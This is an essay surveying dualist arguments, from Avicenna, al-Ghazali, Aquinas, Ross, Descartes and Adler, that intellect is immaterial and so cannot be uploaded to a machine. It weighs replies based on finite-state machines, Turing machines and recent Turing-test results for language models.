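# Can an immaterial intellect be uploaded to a machine? The dualist arguments and the replies

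## The claim, its terms and the steps of the argument

The immateriality of the intellect is the thesis that human beings reason and grasp general ideas by a power that is not, or not wholly, a physical process. Aristotle argued for it in the fourth century BCE, Thomas Aquinas in the thirteenth century CE, and a minority of philosophers still do. Some writers now conclude that nobody could move such an intellect into a computer, and that a computer could at best approximate it. *Your Mind Uploaded in a Computer Would Not Be You*, an article in the American religious magazine First Things, gives a short version of the argument: nobody can digitise an incorporeal soul, so a program without one would "merely impersonate life".

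The claims that intellect is immaterial, that nobody can transfer it, and that machines only imitate it are separate, though people often treat them as one. The same article also argues that uploading would fail even if there were no soul, because so much of a person lies in feeling and in the body. One can therefore deny the transfer without believing in an immaterial intellect. Someone else might believe in immaterial intellects and also believe that any machine built enough like a brain would receive one. In this report, an immaterialist is anyone who holds that intellect is at least partly non-physical, whatever they think about transfer and imitation.

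### Intellect and the rest of the mind

Intellect is the power to grasp general concepts, join them in judgments and reason from one judgment to another, as distinct from sensation, memory and feeling. Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, illustrates the difference with an example from an old logic textbook. Someone who looks at a circle on a blackboard sees a figure of a definite size in a definite place. The concept of a circle leaves out size and place, and it applies to every circle. Philosophers call the object of a general concept a "universal", for example triangularity, as opposed to any particular triangle. Concepts also differ from mental images. Most people can picture five trees in a row, but nobody can picture five million trees differently from 4,999,999, though everyone easily understands the difference.

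Philosophers disagree about whether universals exist. Nominalists think there are only particular things, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* (2003) says that most materialists lean toward this view, since it is hard to see how a brain could deal with an abstract object.

Until the seventeenth century, Western philosophers mostly based the case for an immaterial mind on intellect. René Descartes shifted the emphasis to consciousness, in which he included sensory awareness, and the best-known arguments today follow him. One involves a hypothetical deaf scientist who knows every physical fact about hearing and still learns something on first hearing a sound. Another involves a hypothetical "zombie", an exact physical duplicate of a person that has no experience.

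Neither argument is about intellect. For an Aristotelian, pains and smells are bodily events, and dogs have both. A dog's desire can even be about something, such as its dinner. Feser explains that dogs lack concepts, and the classical immaterialist case starts with concepts. So a wholly physical machine that really reasoned would be a counterexample to that case even if it felt nothing, but a machine that felt pain and had no concepts would not.

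This also limits what we can learn from opinion surveys. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 22 per cent accepted or leaned towards dualism and 51 per cent towards materialism. But the question was about consciousness, so we don't know how many of them think the intellect is immaterial.

### Three kinds of dualism, and functionalism

Substance dualism is the view that mind and body are two distinct kinds of thing. Descartes gave it its standard form. For him, a substance is something that can exist by itself. He held that the mind is a substance whose nature is to think, and the body is one whose nature is to take up space. He also held that the two interact, though a substance dualist can deny this. His correspondent Elisabeth of Bohemia asked how two such different things could act on each other. The modern version of her objection is that every bodily movement already seems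 to have a sufficient physical cause, which leaves nothing for the mind to cause. Some dualists reply that laws such as the conservation of energy hold only for closed systems, and that a body with a mind acting on it is not closed.

Hylomorphism, from the Greek words for matter and form, is the view of Aristotle and Aquinas that the soul is the form of a living body. The form of an axe is whatever enables it to cut. Likewise, the soul of an animal is whatever makes its flesh and bone a creature that lives and perceives, not a separate thing inside the body. Someone can hold all this without being a dualist. But Aristotle made an exception for the intellect, and Aquinas went further, holding that intellectual activity has no bodily organ and that the human soul can exist without its body, though only as an incomplete substance. Oderberg defends a present-day version in *Concepts Dualism and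 Human Intellect* and expects the central argument to suit Cartesians too, and perhaps some property dualists.

Property dualism is the view that there is only one kind of thing, the physical, but that it has mental properties not reducible to physical ones. This goes further than saying that psychology needs its own vocabulary. No formula of physics will replace the word "hurricane" as "H2O" can replace "water", yet a hurricane is only air and water in motion. Property dualists think that minds, unlike hurricanes, involve properties beyond the physical ones. Zimmerman (2005), in *Dualism in the Philosophy of Mind*, gives being in pain and thinking of Vienna as examples of mental properties. Property dualists have usually argued from examples like pain. A property dualist could consistently hold that thinking of Vienna is wholly physical, and would then not be an immaterialist about intellect.

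The main opposing view is functionalism, which defines a mental state by what it does, so that anything with the right organisation has that state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately crude example, in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, the wish to be rid of the state, and wincing. Some kind of nerve activity may fill that role in humans, and if something else fills it in a Martian or an android, the Martian or android is also in pain. Functionalists give the same sort of account of judging and inferring. Most functionalists are materialists, but their definition also allows a non-physical state to fill the role, which matters for the argument about copying.

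### What "finite machine" can mean

In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam's early functionalism described a mind by a table of instructions. Each instruction has the form "if the machine is in state *S* and receives input *I*, it goes into state *S′* and produces output *O*". A machine of this kind with a fixed number of states and no other memory is a finite-state machine. It needs only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", to tell whether a row of ones and zeros of any length contains an even number of ones.

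A finite-state machine also cannot do other simple tasks, such as checking that a run of *a*'s is followed by an equally long run of *b*'s, for runs of any length. Suppose the machine has *k* states. There are *k* + 1 possible runs of between 0 and *k* *a*'s, so at least two of them, of different lengths *m* and *n*, must leave the machine in the same state. It will then respond in the same way to whatever follows either run. If it rightly accepts *m* *b*'s after *m* *a*'s, it will wrongly accept *m* *b*'s after *n* *a*'s.

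A Turing machine gets around this with a memory tape. The British mathematician Alan Turing introduced the idea in 1936, and *Turing on Computation, Memory and Behavior* quotes the passage in which he compares a man computing a number to a machine with a finite number of conditions and a tape. At each step the machine reads one square of the tape, looks up the symbol and its current state in a table, writes a symbol, moves one square left or right and enters its next state. To compare the two runs, it can go back and forth, crossing off one *a* and one *b* each time. Its set of rules is finite, but its tape is unlimited. By the standard definition, something is computable if a Turing machine can compute it.

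A Turing machine's tape is a potential infinity, meaning that it can always be extended, though only a finite part of it exists at any time. An actual infinity would exist all at once. A Turing machine fills only finitely many squares in any calculation that ends.

"Finite machine" can mean a machine with finitely many rules or one with finite memory. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) described a human clerk who follows a finite book of fixed rules and has an unlimited supply of paper. A desktop computer has both finitely many rules and finite memory. With *n* bits of memory it has at most 2ⁿ configurations, so strictly speaking it is a very large finite-state machine.

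The American philosopher James Ross gives the most developed recent dualist argument in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992). It concerns what he calls a pure function, a form of thought, such as adding, that fixes the result for every possible case. Most sums are too long for anyone to finish, but Ross treats this as a fact about the people doing them, not about adding itself. He denies that he is counting the states a person can be in. His argument therefore differs from a simpler one, which says that a person must be more than a machine because a person can think of any number and a machine is finite. The simpler argument does not show this, because a finite set of rules can cover endlessly many cases, and people run out of memory as machines do.

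### What uploading would involve

Uploading means scanning a brain and running a model of it on a computer, with the aim that the person or mind continues there. The scan would record the brain's parts and connections in enough detail for engineers to build the model, a program that computes how the activity of each part changes in response to the others. They would then run the model, connected to a body or simulated surroundings. The model is an emulation if it reproduces the working of the brain closely enough to produce the same behaviour.

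Warby (2021), in *A Critical Enquiry into the Metaphysics for Mind Uploading*, defines uploading as the migration of a specific person's mind, including memories and desires, from one substrate to another. "Migration" describes the result people hope for, but engineers would be making a copy, and even a perfect emulation would leave open whether the person had migrated.

### The argument in five steps

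Put as plainly as possible, the argument from the nature of intellect to the failure of uploading runs as follows.

1. Intellect has a certain feature, F.
2. Nothing physical has F.
3. So intellect is not physical.
4. What is not physical cannot be copied by copying a brain.
5. A machine is wholly physical, so it can only approximate intellect.

Philosophers have proposed different things as F. Aquinas, who contrasts the finite body with the unlimited intellect, takes it to be the scope of what we can think about. Ross, who uses the example of an adding machine, takes it to be the determinate form of a thought. Whatever F is, step 3 follows from the first two steps if read modestly. Ross concludes only that some thinking is not *wholly* physical, and he allows that human thought may be impossible without feeling or the senses. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny that intellect has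 F or find something physical that also has it.

The last two steps, from "intellect is not physical" to "copying a brain will not copy it", need the further premise that an immaterial intellect does not come with the right physical organisation. The first three steps do not supply this premise. Immaterialists themselves believe that an intellect comes with every human body that develops in the ordinary way, although no person supplies it separately. They therefore need to explain why a new human brain should bring an intellect and a running emulation should not. They may well have an explanation, which will depend on the kind of dualism. A hylomorphist can object that a soul is the form of a living body, which a computer is not, whereas a property dualist may expect the mental properties to accompany the organisation wherever it occurs.

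Warby, who is sympathetic to uploading, grants the immaterialist that if the mind is not physical, it lies beyond any future science, and so no artefact could constitute the same mind. This does not follow, since parents have always produced thinking children without a science of how they do it. The word "same" raises a further problem. Even if an intellect did arise in the machine, it might not be the intellect of the person whose brain was scanned, and materialists and immaterialists alike need a premise about personal identity to say whether it is.

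Step 5 depends on three more unstated assumptions. The first is that a machine has no immaterial side. Its builders put in only physical parts, but the food that builds a human body is also physical, so having physical ingredients does not rule out an immaterial side. The second is that F is essential to intellect. If F only happens to belong to human intellect, a machine without it might have an intellect of another kind. The third is that a machine without F can approximate what intellect does but not match it. The absence of F does not establish this by itself, because it is compatible with a machine getting everything wrong or everything right.

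### Three senses of "approximate"

A machine may approximate intellect by giving the right answers most of the time. For example, a device that rounds each number to the nearest ten before adding gives 90 for 38 + 45, which is close, and 90 for 40 + 50, which is exactly right. We can measure this kind of approximation by counting the errors, and better engineering can reduce them.

Or the machine may always give the right answer, but by another process. Ross imagines a device that goes to an address, takes out an envelope with the answer inside and hands it over unopened. This is a look-up table, a store that pairs each possible input with a reply written in advance. Its answers could match those of addition, but Ross denies that it adds. He distinguishes simulating a process, which means reproducing its results or structure, from realising it, which means being a genuine instance of it.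 Pilots in a flight simulator really learn but only simulate flying. Counting errors does not show whether something is adding, since a person can make mistakes while adding, and the envelopes may never contain one.

Finally, a machine may carry out the same process to a lower degree. A child who can follow a short proof but gets lost in a long one reasons the way a mathematician does, only less far. Anyone who describes a machine this way grants it some intellect, so an immaterialist who holds that nothing physical has F at all cannot do so unless F comes in degrees.

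Ross's own F does not come in degrees. An inference of the form "if p then q; p; therefore q" either preserves truth in every case or is not that inference, and he insists that valid reasoning cannot merely approximate its form. His comparison with doors, which approximate the rectangles of geometry but are never perfect ones, is a little misleading, because a carpenter can make a door more nearly rectangular. He is clearer when he writes that the machine "adds the way puppets walk". The machine approximates addition by a different process, and on his view one with a flawless record would be no nearer to adding than one that often failed.

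## Aquinas: a finite body and an intellect without limit

The oldest candidate for F is the intellect's reach. However many numbers someone has understood, they could always understand another. Thomas Aquinas argued in the *Summa contra Gentiles* (early 1260s) that no finite body has such a power, and that the intellect is therefore not a body. He was drawing on the Persian philosopher Ibn Sina (d. 1037), known to Latin readers as Avicenna. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arabic and Islamic Psychology and Philosophy of Mind* explains that Avicenna followed Plato rather than Aristotle in separating soul from body. He held that a soul comes into being with a particular body but does not need that body to go on existing.

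Aquinas's argument closely resembles one of Avicenna's. Avicenna held that the things an intellect can grasp, which he called "intelligibles", are potentially infinite, meaning that the intellect takes them in one at a time and never reaches a last one. He thought that no body, and no power seated in a body, could have such a capacity. He spent much more effort on another argument, which is about parts.

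### A concept has no halves

Avicenna held that every body has parts, which have parts of their own, without end. Whatever is spread over a body also has parts, since half of a white wall carries half the white. Moad (2010), in *On the First and Second Proofs of the Eighteenth Discussion*, explains why Avicenna thought concepts can't be divided endlessly. The concept "human" breaks up only into the parts of its definition, "rational" and "animal", and this analysis has to stop at concepts with no parts. If such a concept were in some region of the brain, a thing without parts would be spread over a thing with endless parts. Avicenna thought this impossible and concluded that whatever holds the concept is not a body.

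To meet the objection that knowledge need not be spread over the brain, Avicenna had a version of the argument that assumes only a "relation" between the concept and a region of the brain. If the concept has no relation to any part of the region, it has none to the region. If it has a relation to only some parts, the other parts play no role and we can ignore them. If it has a relation to every part, then either each part has the whole concept, so that the person knows the same thing infinitely many times at once, or each part has a different piece of it, and the concept has pieces after all.

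### Al-Ghazali's sheep

The theologian al-Ghazali (d. 1111) examined ten arguments for an immaterial soul in *Tahafut al-Falasifa* (*The Incoherence of the Philosophers*) and rejected them all as proofs. His list begins with the argument from parts and does not include the one from the endless number of intelligibles. Al-Ghazali himself believed in an immaterial soul and thought that religion supported the belief. He even allowed that the philosophers had made it probable, but he denied that they had demonstrated it by reason alone.

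His main objection uses Avicenna's own account of animals. A sheep that has never met a wolf still runs from one. It sees the wolf's colour and shape, but the wolf's hostility has neither, so Avicenna credited animals with a further faculty, estimation, which perceives such things. He placed this faculty in the brain because he did not think that sheep have immaterial souls. But hostility has no parts either, so if the brain can take it in, lacking parts does not prevent something from being in a body.

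Al-Ghazali considers the reply that the sheep perceives only the hostility of this particular wolf, whereas the intellect grasps hostility in general. He answers that the argument was about division, and half of this wolf's hostility makes no more sense than half of hostility in general. Ibn Rushd, the twelfth-century commentator on Aristotle known in Latin as Averroes, argued instead that some attributes divide by intensity. An eye that loses tissue to disease, for example, still sees, but less well. Moad points out that this doesn't help, because at some stage the loss of tissue ends sight altogether. Sight therefore does not divide without end as the tissue does, and if hostility did, each molecule of the wolf would be slightly hostile.

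Moad thinks the objection is sound but adds that a follower of Avicenna could keep the argument and give up the theory of estimation. Averroes did give it up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that imagination and memory could perform the same functions. This removes the contradiction from Avicenna's system, but it doesn't resolve the case of the sheep, which has only a body with which to recognise a danger that has no shape.

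Al-Ghazali also argues that philosophers are misled by speaking of knowledge as an "impression" on its bearer, which makes them think of a colour on a surface. He says attributes may belong to things in other ways, and nobody has a complete list of those ways. I think a knot is a good example of an attribute that belongs to its bearer differently from a colour.

Avicenna assumes that a relation missing from each part must also be missing from all the parts together, so his list of cases leaves out anything that belongs only to the whole. A knot, for example, belongs to the arrangement of the whole rope. The rope can be divided endlessly, but no centimetre of it contains the knot or a hundredth of the knot. Avicenna's defender can reply that a knot is only the positions of bits of rope, whereas a concept is not the position of anything, but this reply assumes what the argument was supposed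 to prove.

### Infinite power in a finite body

In book II, chapter 49 of the *Summa contra Gentiles*, Aquinas gives eight short arguments that a thinking substance is not a body. The fifth concerns infinity. If such a substance were a body, it would be either finite or infinite. Aquinas thinks Aristotle showed that no infinite body exists, and he holds that no finite body has infinite power. Yet the power of the intellect is "in a manner infinite", because it can understand new kinds of number without end by adding, and the same holds for shapes and proportions. It also knows universals, each of which covers a potentially infinite number of individuals.

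The words "in a manner" qualify the claim, since Aquinas did not believe that anyone ever knows infinitely many things. In the later *Summa Theologiae* he says that we consider one thing after another, and however many we have considered, we could always consider more. So the infinity is potential, like that of a Turing machine's tape.

That makes the premise about bodies harder to defend. It comes from Aristotle's *Physics*, where it concerns the power to move things. A stronger mover does the same work in less time, so an infinitely strong one would do it in no time at all, which is absurd. But understanding more numbers is not like pushing harder. Aristotle also argued that a finite body could not keep something moving for ever. This is a little closer to the case of the intellect, since it concerns how long a power lasts instead of how strong it is, but no human being does arithmetic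 for ever.

Aquinas needs a different premise, that no finite body has a capacity that covers endlessly many cases. As it stands, this is false. A sieve with two-millimetre holes will sort any grain poured into it, and there is no limit to how many grains that might be. Aquinas would rightly reply that the sieve does not *know* the grains as members of a kind. But then his argument depends on knowledge of the kind, and the infinite number of members adds nothing to it.

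### Universals and the "content fallacy"

Aquinas has a separate argument from universals in the same chapter. A body receives everything in some particular portion of matter, and so as a particular thing. The heat in a poker, for example, belongs only to that poker. If the intellect were a body, its concept of fire would also be a particular, and the intellect would know only particulars. But it knows universals, so it is not a body.

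Robert Pasnau, an American historian of medieval philosophy, has charged Aquinas with a "content fallacy", which means inferring features of the thinking from features of what someone thinks about. A thought about a mile is not a mile long. Triangularity has no place or date, but a thought about it might still occur in someone's head on a Tuesday. Some of Aquinas's other arguments seem even more exposed to the charge. He says that if the intellect were a body it could understand only bodies, but by that reasoning no printed page could be about God. He also says that two bodies cannot contain each other, while two intellects do so whenever each understands the other, but bodies can contain each other in a similar sense when two people each carry a photograph of the other.

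A Thomist, or follower of Aquinas, can answer that this misreads his theory of knowledge. For Aquinas, an intellect that understands fire takes on the form of fire itself, not merely something that stands for fire. The form exists differently in the intellect than in matter, since matter that fully takes on the form of fire burns and the intellect does not. Aquinas says Empedocles missed this difference when he claimed that the soul knows fire by fire and earth by earth. The same piece of matter also cannot be both hot and cold, but the intellect grasps hot and cold together and understands each through the other. On this reading, Aquinas argues from the way a form exists in the knower, which is a feature of the thinking.

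The answer meets the charge, but only for people who accept the theory, and the theory has a gap. Aquinas says that colour passes through the air without colouring it. He also gives sight a bodily organ, although an eye that sees red does not turn red. So on his own account, matter can carry a form without becoming the thing that has it. The fact that the intellect does not catch fire when it thinks of fire is therefore no evidence that it is immaterial, and the argument has to rest entirely on the generality of thought.

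Al-Ghazali had already tried to explain general concepts without an immaterial mind. Someone who sees water for the first time acquires a form of it. They acquire no new form when they see more water, because the first one serves for both. If they see a hand and later a smaller, darker hand, they acquire a new size and a new colour, but not a new form of a hand. The form in their head is as particular as anything else, and is universal only in that it bears the same relation to every hand.

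A Thomist can fairly ask what sets up that relation. A trace left by one glass of water might stand for all water, all clear liquids, or just that glass, and al-Ghazali does not say what determines which one it stands for. Ross bases his argument from determinate form on the same question about addition.

Present-day physicalists have a further reply to the argument from universals. *Avicenna's and Mullā Ṣadrā's Arguments for Immateriality of the Soul* objects that Avicenna and Mullā Ṣadrā, a seventeenth-century Persian philosopher, both assume a materialist must locate the concept itself in the brain. People who identify the mind with the brain say instead that *grasping* the concept is a brain state, and a state of grasping something without parts can itself have parts. The article adds that many philosophers now accept externalism, the view that what a thought is about depends partly on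 things outside the thinker's head. Similarly, a footprint is the print of a particular boot because that boot made it, and examining the mud alone would not show which of two identical boots did. These replies show that Avicenna and Aquinas did not rule out a physical intellect, but they do not yet answer the Thomist's question of how a brain state comes to be a grasp of triangularity in particular.

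### An intellect that knows itself

Two more of Aquinas's arguments concern reflection. Following Aristotle, he holds that a body never acts on the whole of itself. When an animal moves itself, for example, one part of it moves another. But the intellect, he argues, understands the whole of itself. It can also understand its own activity, so a person can understand something, understand that they understand it, and so on indefinitely.

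Avicenna's school had argued similarly that an eye does not see itself, so if the intellect worked through an organ, it could not know itself either. Al-Ghazali replied that the senses already differ from one another. Touch requires contact with its object, but the eye cannot see an object pressed against it. The intellect might therefore be a bodily sense that differs from the others in perceiving itself. He gives the example of people who have looked at many animals and conclude that all of them chew by moving the lower jaw, until they meet a crocodile, which he says moves the upper one. A crocodile's lower jaw is in fact the hinged one, but he is right that five senses are too few to support a law about all bodily powers.

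Computers provide a better example than crocodiles. A program that counts the words in a file can count all the words in its own text. Aquinas could fairly reply that here too one part acts on another, because the processor reads text in the memory, and that counting words is not understanding. But it is not obvious that human beings do any better at taking in the whole of themselves. People know *that* they are thinking, but they know so little about *how* they do it that psychologists have to run experiments to find out.

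The endless series adds less to the argument than it seems to, because a single rule, "put 'I understand that' in front of the last sentence", produces every member. Few people can follow the meaning past the fourth or fifth.

### Two states and endless sums

Aquinas's other reason for calling the intellect infinite was that it can go on through the numbers. A very small machine can do something similar. A serial adder works on binary numbers, which use only the digits 0 and 1, with columns for ones, twos, fours, eights and so on. Six is 110 and seven is 111. The machine reads one column at a time, starting from the right, and writes one digit of the answer. All it has to retain from one column to the next is whether there is a 1 to carry, so it needs two states, "carry" and "no carry". It adds six and seven like this:

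| Column | Digits read | State before | Digit written | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 0 and 1 | No carry | 1 | No carry |
| Twos | 1 and 1 | No carry | 0 | Carry |
| Fours | 1 and 1 | Carry | 1 | Carry |
| Eights | 0 and 0 | Carry | 1 | No carry |

The digits written, read from last to first, are 1101, which is binary for thirteen. There are four possible pairs of digits and two states, so eight rules describe the machine completely, and they give the right sum for any two whole numbers. Adding two numbers of a million digits each takes a million and one steps and no extra states. The machine never contains either number or their sum. It only needs something outside it to supply the digits and store the answer.

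Multiplication is harder. Suppose a machine with three states reads two numbers in the same way and must write their product. If both numbers are sixteen, or 10000 in binary, the product is 256, which in binary is a 1 followed by eight zeros. After the fifth column, only blank columns remain, which count as zeros. The machine must still write zeros in columns six, seven and eight and a 1 in column nine. But it has only three states, so it must start two of these four columns in the same state. Since its input no longer changes, it will keep repeating what it did between those two columns, which was to write zeros, and it will never write the 1. A machine with more states fails in the same way when squaring a larger power of two.

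As with the runs of *a*'s and *b*'s, the obstacle is memory. Long multiplication has few rules and works for numbers of any length, provided the paper does not run out. (When Kurt Gödel asked whether the human mind surpasses every "finite machine", he meant machines with finitely many rules and unlimited paper.) People need paper too. Hardly anyone can multiply two twenty-digit numbers in their head, but almost anyone can with enough paper. Human beings have an unlimited capacity only in the sense that they can go on for as long as the paper lasts, and finite machines have that capacity too.

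### Counting thoughts and brain states

Besides his main argument, Ross has a modern one that relies on counting rather than on Aristotle's physics. Suppose each judgment is a brain state, or a brain state completely determines it. A brain has a finite number of states. The online text of Ross's chapter gives the maximum for one person as "2 x 10240", which is probably 2 × 10²⁴⁰ with a lost superscript, since the same text prints N squared as "N2". There are more truths of simple arithmetic than that. So either one brain state serves for several judgments, in which case it is not identical with any of them and does not determine any of them by itself, or there are simple sums that nobody could ever understand. Ross asks why, in that case, no one has ever come across one. He imagines an accountant who does sums all day until he runs out of brain states and goes blank, and a talkative person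 who falls silent for the same reason.

His figure greatly underestimates the number of states a brain could be in. Eight hundred on-off switches have more combinations than that, and a human brain has roughly 86 billion nerve cells. This does not weaken the argument, because the number of sums is infinite and so exceeds any finite number of brain states.

But a simple calculation explains why nobody has met the blank accountant. Someone who had ten new thoughts every second for eighty years, without sleeping, would have about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ thoughts. Thirty-five switches have 2³⁵ combinations, or about 3.4 × 10¹⁰. That would be enough for a lifetime even if every thought permanently used up one combination.

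We can just as easily explain why no one has come across a simple sum they can't do. If each sum had its own state, starting with the smallest numbers, Ross's own maximum number of states would not run out until the numbers had more than 120 digits. Nobody can take in two arbitrary numbers of that length at a glance, so the limit would lie well beyond the sums that people find simple.

Ross anticipates the point about the accountant. He writes that the exhaustion "need never actually happen", since his argument is about what people are able to do, and there would not be enough states for the abilities they claim. This is a reasonable answer to the calculation about lifetimes, because someone who can speak English is able to produce any of an enormous number of sentences but will produce very few of them.

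The adder is a more serious difficulty, because it too has an ability that covers every sum, yet it has only two states. Each sum corresponds to a sequence of states, and the number of possible sequences doubles with every step. The "carry" state occurs in endlessly many sums and is not identical with any of them, just as Ross says of a brain state that serves for several thoughts, but it does not follow that the summing is nonphysical. A physicalist can say that a judgment is also something a brain does over time, and that the number of such processes has no fixed limit if the person has time and paper.

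Ross would not accept this, because he holds that comprehension, unlike a spoken sentence, "has to happen all at once". If he is right, a judgment cannot be a sequence of states, and the comparison with the adder fails.

The disputed premise is that a person can understand any one of infinitely many truths, each as a whole and in an instant. This is plausible for 7 + 5 = 12 but not for the sum of two 300-digit numbers, which people work out column by column, much as the adder does. Ross holds that anyone who really adds two small numbers is already using an ability that covers the large ones. But if one ability covers every case, a person does not need a separate state for each case, and counting states cannot show that the ability is immaterial. Ross would have to show that no physical thing can have the ability even when it adds two and two, which is what his main argument tries to do.

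## Descartes: a machine that talks

In 1637 Descartes published an argument that the mind is immaterial, which an engineer could one day refute. In Part V of his *Discourse on the Method*, he imagines machines that look and move like human beings and gives two tests for telling them from real people. He offered no tests for telling a mechanical monkey from a real one, because he believed that real monkeys were machines too.

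The first test is conversation. Descartes could imagine a machine that uttered words, even in response to what people did to it. It might ask what they wanted if pressed in one place, and cry out that they were hurting it if pressed in another. But he could not imagine a machine that put words together in new ways to answer whatever anyone said to it, which even the dullest human being can do. The second test is action. A machine might do some things as well as people or better, but its failures at others would show that it did not act from understanding.

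Descartes gave his argument for the second test, but it applies to both tests. He called reason "a universal instrument, which can be used in all kinds of situations" (as translated in a quotation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*), whereas a bodily organ needs a particular arrangement for each action. He concluded that it is impossible "for all practical purposes" for a machine to have enough organs to act the way reason makes people act.

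### From talk to an immaterial soul

Descartes explained this practical kind of certainty in his *Principles of Philosophy* (1644) with the example of a coded message. A reader guesses that each letter stands for the next one in the alphabet and finds that the decoded text is sensible Latin. The guess could still be wrong, but if the message is long, that would be too great a coincidence to believe.

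The argument from the two tests is of the same sort. Philosophers now call it an inference to the best explanation, and it runs roughly like this:

1. Human beings can answer whatever anyone says to them, and can act sensibly in situations they have never met before.
2. A mechanism could do this only with a separate arrangement of parts for each kind of remark and situation, and no body has room for enough of them.
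3. A power of reason that is not an arrangement of bodily parts would explain it.
4. So human beings almost certainly have such a power.

Step 2 implies that nobody will ever build a machine that passes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reads Descartes this way, linking his denial that machines can think to his confidence that none could talk and act as adults do. If someone built such a machine, step 2 would be false, and human conversation would no longer be evidence of anything immaterial.

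Descartes had another argument for dualism, which a talking machine would not affect. In the *Meditations* (1641) he reasons that he can clearly conceive of himself as a thinking thing without a body, so his mind and body must be distinct. A talking machine would therefore have weakened his case less than that of someone who relied on the tests alone.

Step 2 was plausible in 1637 because the most impressive machines were clocks and the water-driven statues in royal gardens, and each of their movements needed its own wheel or pipe. But the two-state adder shows that a mechanism need not have a part for every case, since its eight rules cover every sum. In 1936 Turing described a single machine, now called a universal Turing machine, that reads a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and then does whatever that machine would do. It is a universal instrument for calculation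 and needs no new organ for a new task. Turing's result removes Descartes's reason for thinking that no mechanism could manage conversation, though it does not show that conversation is a kind of calculation.

The French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie had rejected the prediction long before, in *L'Homme machine* (*Man a Machine*), published in 1747. He agreed with Descartes that animals are machines, and thought people were too. Fever, wine and opium alter how people think, which suggested to him that the body does the thinking. He believed apes needed only education to speak, and proposed teaching one by the methods the Swiss doctor Johann Conrad Amman used with deaf pupils. He also pointed to the inventor Jacques de Vaucanson, who had made a mechanical duck and, with more skill, a mechanical flute player. La Mettrie thought a talking machine would take even more skill, but that nobody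 could call it impossible anymore.

The evidence from fever is weak against Aquinas, who agreed that thinking needs a healthy brain and denied only that a brain is enough. La Mettrie hoped that apes could learn language, but although researchers in the twentieth century taught chimpanzees to use signs, no chimpanzee learned to hold a conversation. Nobody could check what La Mettrie wrote about machines for more than two centuries.

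### Adler's promise to admit error

The American philosopher Mortimer Adler (1902–2001) defended the argument from universals in *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (1967). He thought the argument was sound but doubted it would persuade many materialists, so he also took up Descartes's challenge. *The Challenge to the Computer* (2004), a reprint of his discussion of machines, sets aside the question "Can machines think?" as too loose to answer. Adler asked instead for a single demonstration, in which a machine converses in a language such as English the way people do.

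Adler chose conversation because people already rely on it as evidence. They credit human beings with concepts, and deny them to other animals, because only human beings speak in sentences. Adler thought that if a machine also spoke in sentences, people would be equally justified in crediting it with concepts. The conclusion that conceptual thought is immaterial "would be falsified by observable facts", and he would have to search his premises for the mistake.

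Adler repeated the promise in his 1990 book *Intellect* (reprinted in 2020). If engineers built a machine that could converse with a human being, he wrote, "I, too, would admit error in the arguments I have so far advanced." The test was deliberately lopsided, because a success would settle the matter but each failure would only make immaterialism more probable. In an August 1967 lecture, *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (reprinted in 2007), he had said he expected a decisive answer within fifty to a hundred and fifty years.

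Adler bet that the machine would fail, and *Angelism and Politics*, his notes for a 1982 lecture (reprinted in 2019), gives what he considered the best reason. Suppose programmers supply a machine with replies to *N* questions. However large *N* is, the interrogator can ask one more, and the machine will have no reply. This repeats Descartes's point about organs, and it works against a machine that can only give stored replies. Adler saw that the argument would not apply to a machine that could learn, but he thought it highly unlikely that anyone would build one.

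Language models are machines of roughly that kind. A language model is a program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Engineers train it on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting billions of numbers inside it to improve its predictions. They do not write its replies or teach it grammar, yet it can respond to questions that nobody has asked before.

Adler considered whether someone could defend the immaterial intellect even if a machine passed the test, by saying that the machine had one too. He dismissed this as fanciful because it would mean claiming that "an immaterial factor crept in and hid itself in the works". But Turing had already taken the idea seriously in 1950, in his reply to the objection that God gives souls only to human beings. He answered that people who build thinking machines would no more usurp God's power than parents do, since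 both would be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates". Adler's only objection is that the machine's parts are all material, but so is the food that builds a human body. However, an immaterialist who accepts the idea can no longer say that machines merely imitate thought.

### The imitation game and its results

Turing based his test on a party game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and give typed answers to an interrogator, who has to work out which is which. Turing proposed putting a machine in the man's place and asking whether the interrogator would do any better. He predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) quotes a 1952 remark in which Turing asked for a jury "who should not be expert about machines".

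Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, have run a series of such tests. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) describes the first, a public online game. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports the second, in which each participant was randomly assigned a five-minute conversation with either a person or a program. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports the third, which was closest to Turing's own design. Each participant conversed with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was the human. Jones and Bergen ran this test on two separate groups of people and registered their plans in advance.

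All three tests included ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitates a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's words into questions. The percentages are the share of conversations in which the judge took the partner for a human.

| Test | Language models | ELIZA | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, public game | GPT-4 with its best instructions 49.7%, GPT-3.5 20% | 22% | 66% |
| 2024, one partner | GPT-4 54% | 22% | 67% |
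| 2025, two partners at once | GPT-4.5 73%, LLaMa-3.1-405B 56%, GPT-4o 21% | 23% | 27% against GPT-4.5, 44% against LLaMa |

If judges in the 2025 test had guessed, they would have picked each partner as the human about 50 per cent of the time. The result for LLaMa, a model from Meta, did not differ significantly from that, so "indistinguishable" describes LLaMa but not GPT-4.5, a model from OpenAI. Judges could in a sense tell GPT-4.5 apart from people, but they usually mistook it for the human, and reversing all their verdicts would have made them right 73 per cent of the time.

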